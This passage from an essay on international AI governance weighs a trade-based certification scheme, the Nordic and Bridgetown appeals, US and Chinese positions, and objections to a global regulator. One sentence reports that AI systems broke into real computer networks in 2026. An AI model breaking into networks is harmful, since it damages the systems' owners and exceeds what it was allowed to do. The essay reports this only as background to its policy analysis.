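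Aviation has a similar system, in which the International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and the United States checks whether foreign regulators meet them. In May 2021 the United States downgraded Mexico's safety rating, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States until September 2023. The downgrade put pressure on the Mexican government without requiring foreign officials to license Mexican aircraft.

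The certification scheme could also start small, without a two-thirds vote of all the world's countries. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that even a few major players could set the first standards, and that others would join to keep their access to trade.

Certification would work better against some countries than others. A small exporter could hardly afford to lose its markets, but members that relied on American models and chips would hurt themselves by decertifying the United States. Customs officers would struggle to tell whether an engineer had designed an imported pump with an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues exclude military and intelligence systems, which they expect will need separate rules, so a country could move its riskiest work into a defence ministry without losing its certificate.

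The scheme could also favour restriction more than its designers intend. If the organization decertified countries only for being too lax, every national regulator would have reason to be strict, and no country would lose trade for wrongly refusing approval. A certifier with a dual mandate could require deadlines and appeals as well as safety tests. It could also help poorer countries set up competent regulators, since those that could not afford one might otherwise lose trade.

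### Positions from September to December 2026

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The appeal asks companies for mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give all regions access to expertise. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

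Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews. Stubb also prefers a body like the IAEA, within the UN, but he left its form open because some governments are wary of the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, but the appeal does not mention them, so its signatories have not ruled out either.

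The appeal leaves the hardest decisions for later, including who would determine that a model had crossed a threshold. Governments could not easily avoid the meeting if the institution's own scientists decided this, but if members had to vote on it, a country could protect its own company by persuading enough others to vote no. The appeal also doesn't specify what governments could do once they had met.

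Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa are among the signatories. The United States, China, Britain and France have not signed the appeal, which is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. Støre still hopes to involve Britain, which next takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He also hopes to involve the G7 group of rich democracies. InfoCom reports that he sees the G20 and G7 as more focused forums than the UN.

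UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Nordic appeal and made his own at the Bridgetown summit on 23 November. He asked governments "to develop within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). At the end of the summit he asked them only to "begin discussions" on one (RTTNews' *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework, Warns Of Historic Shift In Power*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to meet the one-year deadline.

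Guterres wants national rules that work together rather than one set for everyone. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) lists comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from incidents among his aims. These would support a mandate to both promote and restrict AI, but none would give anyone the power to stop a training run.

France has its own initiative, the Paris Call for AI Security. In a video message to the summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. According to RTTNews, he argued that companies should have to agree to its principles to get market access. Like the certification scheme, this would use trade as the incentive, but the condition would apply to companies. Governments can now choose from at least four overlapping efforts: the Paris Call,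 the Nordic appeal, the Bridgetown call and China's new organisation.

The American government has openly opposed international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". A year later, according to The Brussels Times, President Trump brought leading executives together to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation. CBS News quoted him that week as promising that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

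China is more open to international institutions, but not to limits on its own development. The AI governance initiative it announced in October 2023 opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI, and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. Both objections would very likely apply to a certification scheme that withheld chips from outsiders. China has instead backed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In *WAICO emerges*, Hárs (2026) thinks the organization fits well with China's diplomatic ambitions.

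A country can join more than one effort. Kazakhstan is a founding member of the Chinese-backed organisation, according to Fast Company Middle East's *29 nations establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, and its president also signed the Nordic appeal. A new regulator might therefore attract members from both camps, at least while membership requires little of them.

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios and Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. The dialogue could be the start of the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, but so far it has no power over training runs. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either government had made commitments in response to the Bridgetown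 appeal.

### Whether such a body is feasible or needed

The simplest objection is that the countries that matter most don't want such a body. Scher and colleagues concede that there was no political will for their agreement in 2025. They expect that to change once leaders understand the danger, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The events of 2026 give this prediction a little support. AI systems broke into real computer networks, and within months 22 leaders called for oversight. But they only asked governments to explore an institution, and neither the United States nor China signed.

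A body without the United States and China could still agree on tests, share incident reports and help its members use AI safely. It could do little to restrict frontier training, because most of that takes place in those two countries. A lasting ban would also be hard to maintain if only those two joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese halt without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years. They consider that too short, but a regulator could do a lot of model testing and software repair in that time.

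Some critics want stronger action against companies and think that talk of a treaty delays it. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the Nordic appeal on the grounds that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He is right about the delay. Even the IAEA, which had American and Soviet support, was founded more than three years after Eisenhower's speech. But governments can prosecute companies under existing law while they negotiate a treaty, and European courts would have trouble imprisoning an executive who stayed in China or the United States.

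Others doubt that an international body is needed, since countries can regulate their own developers and companies can regulate themselves. But The Brussels Times reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, and a country that regulates alone may lose companies to its neighbour. Trager and colleagues add that both the harms and the supply chains behind AI products cross borders. This is a strong argument for common rules, though countries could coordinate them through a treaty without a central regulator.

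Others argue that societies should build defences and adapt, as they do with most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues reply that attackers may get some abilities before defenders are ready, and that biological weapons may always be easier to use than to defend against. Their reply is more persuasive about biological weapons than about software, where defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws. The argument supports restricting a few dangerous abilities, but it doesn't show that the world needs a general ceiling on training.

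The regulator itself could also have too much power. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system that monitored training runs and tracked researchers. They think the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This argument will not convince people who doubt that superintelligence is close, since the surveillance would begin now. Narrower inspection powers and public reports would reduce the risk of abuse, but a council of two governments would struggle to police itself.

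Small countries have the opposite worry, that they will have no power. At Bridgetown, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states often have no say in rules that affect them (Berliner Zeitung). Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance in July had never taken part in an AI debate. A council with one vote per country would give small states more influence than their technology alone would, so the United States and China might refuse to join. One compromise would give every member a vote on shared benefits and their budget, while countries with frontier developers held more of the votes on limits. Small states would still have to accept limits that others had chosen, but they would gain control over the help they received in return.
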